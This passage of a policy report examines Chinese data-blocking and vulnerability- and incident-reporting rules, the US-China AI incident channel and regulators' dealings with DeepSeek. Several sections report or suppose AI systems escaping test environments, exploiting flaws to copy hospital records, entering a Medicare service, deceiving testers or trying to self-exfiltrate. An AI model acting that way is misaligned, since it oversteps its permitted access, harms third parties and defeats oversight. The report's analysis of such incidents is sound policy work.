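The State Council's April 2026 regulations allow the government to declare a particular foreign measure improper. Under Article 6, the Ministry of Justice considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate link to the conduct, and whether China or its companies suffer harm (Xinhua, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial*, 2026). In *From Legality to Justification*, Tang sees this as a conceptual shift because foreign jurisdiction must now be "justified" as well as lawful. Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help with it. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption, but *State Council Decree 835*, an analysis by the international law firm CMS, found no public example of how this works.

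The ministry had made two such findings by late August 2026. Both concerned the European Union's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, under which the European Commission investigates whether subsidies from other governments distort the EU market. The first case, in May, involved Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked Nuctech's European subsidiaries for their employees' emails, which were stored on the parent company's servers in China. Mei argues that the Chinese ban gives the subsidiaries no defence under EU law, so without an exemption they must break one law or the other.

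The second case concerned the online retailer JD.com's planned takeover of the German retailer Ceconomy. A Chinese spokesperson complained that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the investigation, and called for government-to-government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026). CMS notes that the announcement did not dispute the EU's right to review the takeover. It also did not specify which requests were excessive, so companies do not know where the limit is.

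An AI developer could easily end up in Nuctech's position, with a European office whose test records are on a server in Beijing. Neither case involved AI, but Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026) gives AI technology as an example of a sensitive field where Chinese authorities are more likely to act. It also notes that the Nuctech order came while the EU was still investigating, so even answering investigators' questions can be risky.

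The heaviest penalties first require a "prohibition order" addressed to particular companies or people. CMS knew of none that had been issued. Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts* (2026) warns that a company that defies one could lose the right to exchange data with anybody outside China. For a developer that sells access to its model abroad, this would probably be worse than any fine under the Data Security Law. China can also put foreigners who help carry out an improper measure on a "malicious entity list", which may mean visa bans, frozen assets and exclusion from the Chinese market.

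### A request for safety-test results

Suppose a developer in Guangzhou has tested whether its model helps people hack into computer networks. It keeps the unpublished results on a server in the city. A foreign regulator with the power to fine AI companies writes to ask for the results.

The results are records of information stored on the mainland, so Article 36 covers them even if they are harmless. The regulator very likely counts as a law enforcement institution, since Zhou and colleagues include the SEC and read the term as covering any executive branch of the American government. The developer therefore needs approval. Article 36 doesn't give the CAC the task of granting it, though the CAC is the obvious place to start because it already has the company's filing. Explaining the results on a call instead of sending them may not avoid the need for approval, because Liu and Qiu think the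 law can cover even witness interviews. If the Ministry of Justice had already declared the regulator's investigation improper, the developer would also need an exemption.

A request might also come from a foreign government's testing institute, which cannot fine anyone or ban anything. On an ordinary reading, the institute is neither a judicial nor a law enforcement body. Liu and Qiu argue similarly that Article 36 does not cover arbitration, because a tribunal is not a foreign state's court. But on the wide reading that Zhou and colleagues suggest, a government institute could count, especially if it belongs to a department that also enforces rules. The American government's AI testing centre is part of the Department of Commerce, which enforces export controls.

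The developer's lawyers would also want to know who else would receive the results. Zhou and colleagues advise companies to assess, before data leaves China, how likely a foreign enforcement body is to become involved. An institute could make approval unnecessary, or at least easier to get, by promising in writing not to pass the results to a regulator. The promise would have to be credible, which is difficult if the institute's government can order it to share the results.

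Some rules apply to the institute regardless of its powers. A developer needs a security assessment by the CAC before it sends "important data", a vaguely defined category, abroad. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, expects the classification of AI training and model data as "important" to matter more as competition grows. Other rules restrict sending information about undisclosed software flaws abroad, which could cover part of a hacking test. Faegre Drinker adds that supply-chain provisions issued alongside the April regulations let officials act against anyone who breaks other laws when gathering supply-chain information in China. An institute that asked which chips the developer uses might have to consider these provisions.

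The developer could instead publish the results, as long as they contain no secrets or important data. Article 36 restricts giving data to particular institutions, and a foreign regulator can read a public web page. The blocking statutes therefore do little to explain why Chinese developers publish so few safety results.

### The case for the laws and the case against

Chinese lawyers mostly defend these laws as protection against foreign governments that bypass the Chinese government. Deng and Dai describe China's position as being that Chinese and foreign investigators alike should go through the other state's government, not directly to companies. The 2018 law makes "equality and reciprocity" a principle of criminal assistance, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018).

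Much of the grievance is with the United States, whose CLOUD Act of 2018 lets investigators demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad. In Caixin's *China’s Tighter Tech Laws Could Stymie U.S. Demands for Data Handover* (2021), the legal scholar Wu Shenkuo suggested that Chinese companies listed in New York could use the new data laws to resist such demands. Some large companies had told Wu that American regulators were already pressing them less. Cooley doubted that an American court would accept the Personal Information Protection Law as a reason to refuse.

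In May 2026 the Commerce Ministry also used a separate set of rules from 2021 to bar anyone in China from applying American sanctions to five Chinese refineries that Washington accused of buying Iranian oil. Morrison Foerster notes that banks in China now risk punishment from one government or the other.

Sovereignty is a good argument when foreign police want to gather evidence in China, since most states would require them to get permission first. It is less convincing in the Nuctech case, where the Commission was asking companies in the EU for their own employees' emails. China also claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad, and Article 4 of the April regulations allows it to act on anything with an "appropriate" connection to China, though the article also provides for settling overlapping claims through treaties, diplomacy or talks between regulators.

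Cory, a trade policy adviser, told the congressional commission in April 2026 that the obligations in Chinese data law "run one way". Companies must classify their data, protect it and ask before moving it, while the state can take what it wants, with no independent court to stop it and no duty to disclose that it has done so. Cory regards Article 36 as part of this design. The Data Security Law does require "strict approval procedures" when police and security services obtain data, but Cory objects that nobody outside the state can check whether they follow these procedures.

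Part of this asymmetry exists in every country, because a government has more power over its own companies than a foreign government does. The lack of an independent check is more serious. A developer that thinks it should be free to share a test result has no realistic way to force a decision, and a foreign government can't tell whether a refusal protects a real secret or only saves an official trouble.

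### American limits on sending data to China

The American government also restricts what companies may send to China. Export controls require a licence for some technical know-how as well as goods such as advanced chips. They generally exempt published information, and whether a company needs a licence depends on what the information is, where it is going and who will use it. A table of pass rates probably wouldn't contain controlled know-how, but a detailed report on how a model helped testers with a dangerous pathogen might well do so.

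The Justice Department's data rule, which took effect in April 2025, restricts transactions that give China and a few other countries access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk, such as genomes, health records and precise locations. It also covers certain government-related data. Cory says it parallels China's own treatment of personal data as a security matter. The rule would rarely affect safety-test results, which don't need to contain sensitive personal data.

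The closest American equivalent to Article 36 is the older Stored Communications Act, which generally stops American providers from giving the contents of users' messages directly to a foreign government unless that government has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. China has no such agreement, so Chinese police who want a suspect's emails from an American provider normally have to ask the American government. But the act does not cover a developer's own test records.

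No general American law requires a developer to get the US government's permission before sending ordinary safety results to the CAC. Other countries also have blocking statutes, and Deng and Dai mention France. Article 36 is unusual because it covers every kind of record and because a company may be unable to find out who can give permission. An American company that needs an export licence can at least apply to a named office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

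## Reporting software flaws and AI incidents in China and to the United States

A developer must still report problems to the Chinese government after filing its chatbot. If it discovers a security flaw in its software, it has two days to tell the industry ministry. If a serious incident hits its network, it may have only a few hours to tell the CAC. Both sets of rules fit AI unevenly because officials wrote them with ordinary computer networks in mind. The American government receives none of these reports, but in September 2026 the two governments promised to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

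### The 2021 rules on security flaws

Anyone who knows about a security flaw in software may be able to exploit it until the maker fixes it. The *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, determine who in China learns of a flaw before it is fixed. The industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the provisions jointly.

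Under Article 7, anyone who provides network hardware or software in China must report a flaw to a platform run by the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. The report names the product and version and describes how the flaw works and how much damage it could do. Two days is often too short to write and test a fix, so the ministry can learn of a flaw while customers are still exposed. The platform passes the report to the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, and to a notification centre linked to the police.

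Article 9 covers people who find flaws in other companies' products. They generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix. They also may not share information about an undisclosed flaw with any overseas organisation or person except the product's maker. A researcher in Hangzhou who finds an undisclosed flaw in Windows can therefore tell Microsoft, but not the American cybersecurity agency or a friend at a foreign university.

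From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report flaws within 24 hours, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. No general American law requires software companies to report unpatched flaws to the government, although American agencies find flaws themselves and sometimes keep them secret for spying. The Chinese rules are unusual because they require makers to report every flaw and restrict whom a finder can tell abroad.

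### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

Less than three months after the rules took effect, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found one of the worst software flaws of the decade. It was in Log4j, a free tool that records what a program does and is built into a huge number of programs. The flaw let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to record a particular line of text. On 24 November 2021 the engineer reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The industry ministry said it learned of the flaw from another organisation on 9 December, when the news was already becoming public.

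Later that month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its threat-sharing platform. Alibaba replied that its engineer had followed industry practice and that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rules. Article 9 allowed the engineer to write to Apache, which makes Log4j, and under Article 7 companies must notify the maker immediately when they find a flaw in a component they use. Alibaba also had to tell the ministry within two days if it counted as a provider of the affected product, which it arguably did, since its own services used Log4j. The ministry didn't have to settle this question before removing Alibaba as a partner, because removal is not a legal penalty. Other companies could still conclude that they should tell the ministry as early as they tell the maker,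 even if the rules don't require it.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j in 2022, worried that China's rules on reporting software flaws would give the Chinese government time to exploit flaws before anyone else could patch them.

### Where the reports go next

In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso tried to trace the reports by working out which bodies had access to the ministry's platform. They found that the partners with which CNCERT shares flaws included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The partners also included the security company Topsec and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which both have past links to military hacking.

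This is good evidence that Chinese spies can read the reports, but weaker evidence that they use them, because Cary and Del Rosso did not trace a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese hackers' growing use of unknown flaws probably reflected the first year of the new rules. The timing fits, but Chinese hackers were also getting better for other reasons.

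Even without proof of an attack, a foreign company that sells software in China has to assume that a report to the ministry may reach an intelligence service. Any Chinese proposal to receive safety reports from American AI developers would raise the same suspicion.

### AI software and flaws found by AI

The rules cover software in general, so they apply to the programs around a model, such as the server that runs it or the framework that lets it use other tools. They fit the model itself less well. If a user finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer may call this a flaw, but there may be no faulty line of code and no patch that reliably fixes it. The rules do not mention this kind of weakness. A cautious developer might report it anyway, but reporting every such prompt within two days would quickly become impractical.

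They also do not distinguish between flaws found by people and flaws found by AI. If a developer's model finds flaws in the developer's own product, the developer has presumably "learned" of them once staff see the output, and would have two days to report them, even if there are several hundred. If the model finds flaws in a foreign company's product, the developer can tell that company.

The developer can't show the flaws to a foreign government's testing institute until they are public. This rules out some of the best evidence from a hacking test, because a list of real, previously unknown flaws is much more convincing than a score. The developer could wait for the fixes, or report only how many flaws the model found, subject to the general limits on foreign requests. As Chinese models improve, more undisclosed flaws will also reach the ministry, and perhaps the Ministry of State Security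 through it.

### Incident reports since November 2025

Incidents fall under separate rules, the CAC's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The measures sort incidents into four grades: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. Companies must report all but the lowest grade. An incident is "relatively major" if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of over 5 million yuan. For the top grade, the figures are 100 million people and 100 million yuan.

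| Who has the incident | First recipient | Deadline | If the incident is major or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | Sector regulator and police | 1 hour | Regulator tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central government departments | The department's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
| Everyone else, including most AI developers | Provincial CAC office | 4 hours | Provincial office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |

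The first report covers what happened, when, how bad it is and what the company has done about it. If the company does not yet know the cause, it can add it later. It must send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Officials punish concealment more heavily if it makes the damage worse, and may be lenient with a company that had reasonable protection and reported on time. The deadlines are short by international standards, and on paper the CAC should hear of a serious network incident the same day.

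The measures define an incident by harm to networks, systems or data, and list software defects among the causes. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that deletes a company's customer records could therefore trigger a report. A model that deceives its testers, or tries and fails to copy itself out of a laboratory, probably would not trigger one, because it has harmed no network. These measures probably would not cover a chatbot that gives someone useful advice on growing a pathogen either. The generative AI measures of 2023 also require reports of illegal content and illegal use by customers, which might cover the pathogen case, but only if the service is offered to the public.

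Beijing has recently paid more attention to AI incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (an American think tank), notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and that Xi Jinping has spoken of technology escaping control. Karson and Koh still consider domestic incident reporting underdeveloped in both China and the United States.

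### Government talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on technology. They announced no agreement and no second meeting. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, but it set up no channel for officials to discuss an AI accident.

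The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Karson and Koh, China's Foreign Ministry announced after the visit that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, with discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned "guardrails". Little of this had visibly happened by 7 September. Asked that day about reports of coming talks, a Chinese spokesperson said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, Shao and Feng (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*.

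The alert system became public on 20 September. Bessent proposed it to Vice Premier He Lifeng during talks at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that it would cover incidents serious enough to be national security events, and that Bessent presented it as a means of communication, nothing like a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen that issue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried Xinhua's account, which confirmed that the teams had discussed AI but did not mention the proposal.

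A CNN report from two days earlier, retold in Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), may have helped. According to the report, an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring, during the conflict with Iran, to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese spokesperson claimed not to know about the incident. Huxiu notes that neither government has linked it to the talks, so the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

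Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments announced an agreement. Xinhua published eight points of consensus, the seventh of which established an AI dialogue, with its next session in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) also announced the dialogue and the channel. As quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use this term, but Xinhua's list used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

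The two governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the announcement, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington about AI but stressed the central role of the United Nations, Xinhua reported.

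Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, Trump told reporters that Xi had agreed to draw up joint safety rules for AI, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

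The Chinese account of the meeting, by Xinhua, is much vaguer. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the channel, joint rules or military decisions, but it does say the two sides will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The table separates the claims both governments have made from those only one has made.

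| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| A channel for AI incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Human control over nuclear weapons use (2024) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| A protocol on non-state actors | Announced by Bessent in May | No public confirmation |
| Alerts for national security threats only | Proposed in September | No public answer |
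| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent | Not in the public summaries |
| Joint safety rules | Agreed, according to Trump | Only "communication and coordination" |
| Humans in all major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Only that AI must stay under human control |

China's silence doesn't prove that Trump or Bessent was wrong, since Chinese summaries of leaders' meetings are usually short and general. American politicians, though, have reasons to exaggerate what they obtained. Either way, a Chinese official asked to honour an item that only the American side announced could truthfully say that Beijing never announced it.

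### What nobody has said about the channel

The agreement provides for a channel but doesn't define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the kind of notice each side would give was also unclear. On 17 November, two months after the New York proposal, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting did not fill these gaps or make clear whether the November session of the dialogue took place separately from the leaders' meeting. The next opportunity to fill them is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness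 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Chinese negotiators explained the vagueness to Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by Chinese state media, saying that time had been very short in September and both sides had left the specifics for November. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what the two sides would need to settle: which risks are major, which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly to give notice, what to share, and what happens to a side that does not report. Setting consequences for not reporting would go well beyond Bessent's idea of a simple line of communication. This isn't an official Chinese position, but state media would be unlikely to publish the idea if Beijing found it offensive.

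The two governments will find it hard to agree on a threshold for sending alerts. Huxiu reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had counted 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control in some way by August 2026, including 306 in July. Sending an alert for each would quickly make the channel useless, but sending only those that one side considers a national security threat would let the sender decide what the other learns. Huxiu sees the threshold as the main unsettled question and expects Beijing to insist on reciprocity so that Washington does not define it alone.

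### From a Chinese developer to Washington

Suppose a developer in Guangzhou is testing an unreleased agent. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds an unknown flaw in an American company's file-transfer software, and uses it to copy records from a hospital group in Ohio. The news has to pass through several organizations to reach Washington through the channel. Neither government has named its hosts for the channel, so the route below assumes that China's Foreign Ministry hosts it with technical help from the CAC, as Karson and Koh suggest.

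1. **The engineers** have to notice. They may see only a failed test and restart it, or take a week to read the logs. The CAC may have no file on an unreleased model, so nobody outside the company would think to ask.
2. **The company's managers and lawyers** grade the incident themselves. They can argue that it harmed no network in China and needs no report. If they do report it to the provincial CAC office, they have four hours, but can leave out the cause for now. They may tell the American software company about the flaw, but not the American government.
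3. **The provincial office** can lower the grade, which removes the one-hour deadline for telling Beijing. Its officials may also have approved the same company's chatbot, and would not enjoy explaining that.
4. **The national authorities** decide whether to tell a foreign government, and no published rule sets a deadline. The police may want to investigate first. The Ministry of State Security may prefer that nobody in America learns of the flaw yet. Officials can also classify the whole matter as a state secret.
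5. **The Foreign Ministry** writes the alert. It could name the developer, the model, the flaw and the hospital group, or it could write that "an AI system" had "malfunctioned" and that the situation was under control.
6. **The American recipient** has to answer, understand the message and pass it to someone who can act. If the FBI then wants the logs, its request to the developer runs into the Chinese blocking laws.

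Most alerts would probably stop at the fourth step, because it is the only one where an official has to choose between a foreign government's interest and a Chinese one and has no deadline for doing so.

### From an American developer to Beijing

In the reverse case, a US company's model would enter a service belonging to a Chinese province. Something close to this has already happened in Australia. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service there during an internal exercise in June 2026. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

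OpenAI's engineers would also have to notice the intrusion, and its lawyers would have reasons to delay reporting it, since an early admission could bring lawsuits at home and a criminal case in China. The law might not require OpenAI to report it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But for loss of control, the definition requires death or injury, so an intrusion into a statistics website would probably not count. Any report to California would still have to reach Washington.

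In Karson and Koh's design, the State Department would run the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre. CAISI already has testing agreements with the main American developers, so companies would know whom to contact. The State Department could still delay an alert while intelligence agencies checked whether it exposed a flaw they were using, or while the White House weighed the political effect of warning Beijing about an American company's mistake. Officials might also remove technical details because of export controls. The Chinese recipient could suspect that the reported accident was a deliberate attack.

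Chinese officials would have much more public information to compare an American alert with than American officials would have for a Chinese one. American companies and journalists publish a good deal about such incidents, as OpenAI did about Medicare.

### What a voluntary alert is worth

The main argument for the channel is that it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese AI agent attacks an American hospital, American officials may take it for an attack by the Chinese state, and a quick call could stop them from retaliating. Karson and Koh argue that the existing lines are poorly suited to this. Calls on the defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice, and diplomats who answer a general hotline may not understand a technical account of what a model did. China also did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy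 in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

Their design is meant to avoid these failures. Civilian agencies would host the channel, because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a dispute. Officials would use it regularly for minor matters, so that they know each other before an emergency. They would share technical facts about accidents, theft and misuse by third parties, and use other channels for accusations against the other state. To qualify, an incident would have to endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, so a model that slowly gets worse would not count.

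A voluntary alert contains only what the sender chooses to reveal, so a government can report a harmless accident to look cooperative and hide a serious one. Silence is even harder to interpret, since it can mean that nothing happened, that the company never told its government, or that the government decided not to pass the information on. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche adds that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

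Karson and Koh accept that the channel would be voluntary, and think it could not exist otherwise. Neither government would have to give up anything enforceable, and because the channel would serve both, neither would have much reason to demand concessions for keeping it open. Karson and Koh suggest a shared template for notifications, which would at least make it clear when a sender leaves a field blank. They also oppose waiting for better domestic reporting, because building the channel will take time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but expects distrust to slow even that.

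These replies are convincing for incidents that cross a border. The hospital group in Ohio will probably find the intrusion eventually, and a Chinese government that knew and kept quiet would look much worse than one that called. The sender therefore has a reason to be honest, and the recipient can check part of the account. Cold War missile notifications worked similarly, because each side could check them against what its satellites, and later its inspectors, found.

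They are much weaker for incidents that stay inside a company. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model deceives its testers, no victim abroad will notice, and neither Chinese reporting rules nor the channel clearly requires anyone to report it. An American laboratory could just as easily keep a similar case from Beijing. A foreign government that wants to know about such cases would need some information about the developer's own testing, which an emergency line is not meant to provide.

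## DeepSeek and foreign authorities

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later its free chatbot was the most downloaded app in the American App Store. The company had already filed with the CAC, but foreign governments knew very little about it. They have since questioned the company, threatened its access to their markets, and downloaded its models to test them. They have learned far more about the models from testing than from DeepSeek itself.

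### Italy: "not in the Italian market"

The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. According to the Garante's *IA* (2025), it asked what personal data the company collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether the company kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek had used to train its models.

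According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to its activities, which, if correct, meant it did not have to answer to the Garante under that law.

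The Garante found that the app was no longer available but the website still worked for people who had already registered. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so the Garante decided that it applied to DeepSeek. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It listed breaches including failure to cooperate, the lack of a representative in the EU, and a privacy policy that was available only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data. In its press statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Garante called DeepSeek's reply wholly insufficient. It also opened an investigation.

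The Garante learned little beyond DeepSeek's legal position. It established that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, but it took this from the company's public privacy policy.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, had more success with DeepSeek. In June 2025 it opened a case about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek had told another Italian authority that it was not in the Italian market, but this time it negotiated and offered clearer warnings. By January 2026 the competition authority had made the commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement.

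### South Korea: suspension and return

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced its investigation on 7 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. CADE's *Privacy violations* reports that DeepSeek admitted it had not fully considered Korean data-protection law and said it was willing to cooperate. In mid-February, DeepSeek stopped new downloads. CADE describes this as voluntary, while The Express Tribune writes that the agency halted the downloads. Both are roughly right, since the commission recommended the suspension and DeepSeek agreed to it.

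The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to at least three companies in China and one in the United States without clear consent. One of them, a cloud company called Volcano Engine that is linked to TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received users' prompts and information about their devices. DeepSeek told the commission that it had sent the data to improve the user experience, and that it had stopped sending prompts on 10 April.

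South Korea got more information from DeepSeek than Italy did, but DeepSeek did not volunteer all of it. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, investigators had detected the app's connections to ByteDance servers before DeepSeek withdrew it. The commission could therefore ask about those connections specifically, and it would have noticed if the answer had left out Volcano Engine.

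DeepSeek corrected some problems during the inspection. On 17 March it let users opt out of having their prompts used for AI development, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). It also introduced age checks. It had previously claimed not to collect children's data, but had not checked users' ages. The commission then told it to delete the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that if DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would count as a formal corrective order and the company would have to report back on what it had done.

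The app returned on 28 April with a privacy policy in Korean. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek partially accepted the recommendations. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

### Why the two outcomes differed

Market size alone does not explain much about why DeepSeek responded differently to South Korea and Italy. Italy has more people than South Korea, and the EU as a whole is a much larger market. DeepSeek may still have wanted the Korean market more, but the two regulators also acted differently. South Korea's commission gave DeepSeek a clear way to return, with a list of corrections to make, and the app was back after about ten weeks. Italy's Garante went from its first question to an order in two days.

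The consequences of giving in probably mattered more. If DeepSeek had accepted that the GDPR applied to it in Italy, it would have struggled to deny that the law applied in the other 26 member states, and the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover. Its concessions in Seoul applied only to South Korea. DeepSeek also had reason to take the Korean commission seriously, because in an earlier case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, the commission had ruled a transfer of data to China illegal and used the breach to justify ordering the deletion of a model.

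DeepSeek may also have been unprepared in January. The Italian letter arrived eight days after the release of R1, and a company with a sudden worldwide hit and few lawyers might have chosen the quickest way to get rid of a problem.

Two later cases provide a little more evidence. The competition case was also in Italy, so market size can't explain why DeepSeek became more cooperative there. However, the authority's demand cost little to meet, and the company had more experience by then. In Germany, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to make its data transfers to China lawful or withdraw its app. It did neither, and in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. DeepSeek had already settled with Seoul, so inexperience is a poor explanation. I would expect this behavior from a company concerned mostly with the cost of complying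 with the GDPR, but a handful of cases can't establish that this was DeepSeek's motive.

Better evidence would include DeepSeek's user numbers and revenue in each country when it replied, and the legal advice it had received. If market incentives drove its behavior, it should comply more often where it earns more, even when regulators demand the same thing. If Chinese law were the obstacle, its refusals should depend on the type of information requested, and it would presumably mention needing approval from Beijing, but the Garante's order records no such argument.

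Neither data-protection authority asked whether the model could help someone build a weapon, which is outside their remit. The European Commission can ask.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Providers of any model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties cover much of what a foreign government would want to know about a Chinese model.

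The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about a third of the EU AI Act's threshold, so the strictest duties do not apply to it automatically, though the Commission can designate a model on other grounds. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission needs training figures that the developer may not have published.

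The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is unclear whether any went to a Chinese developer. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), so it can't examine every model closely.

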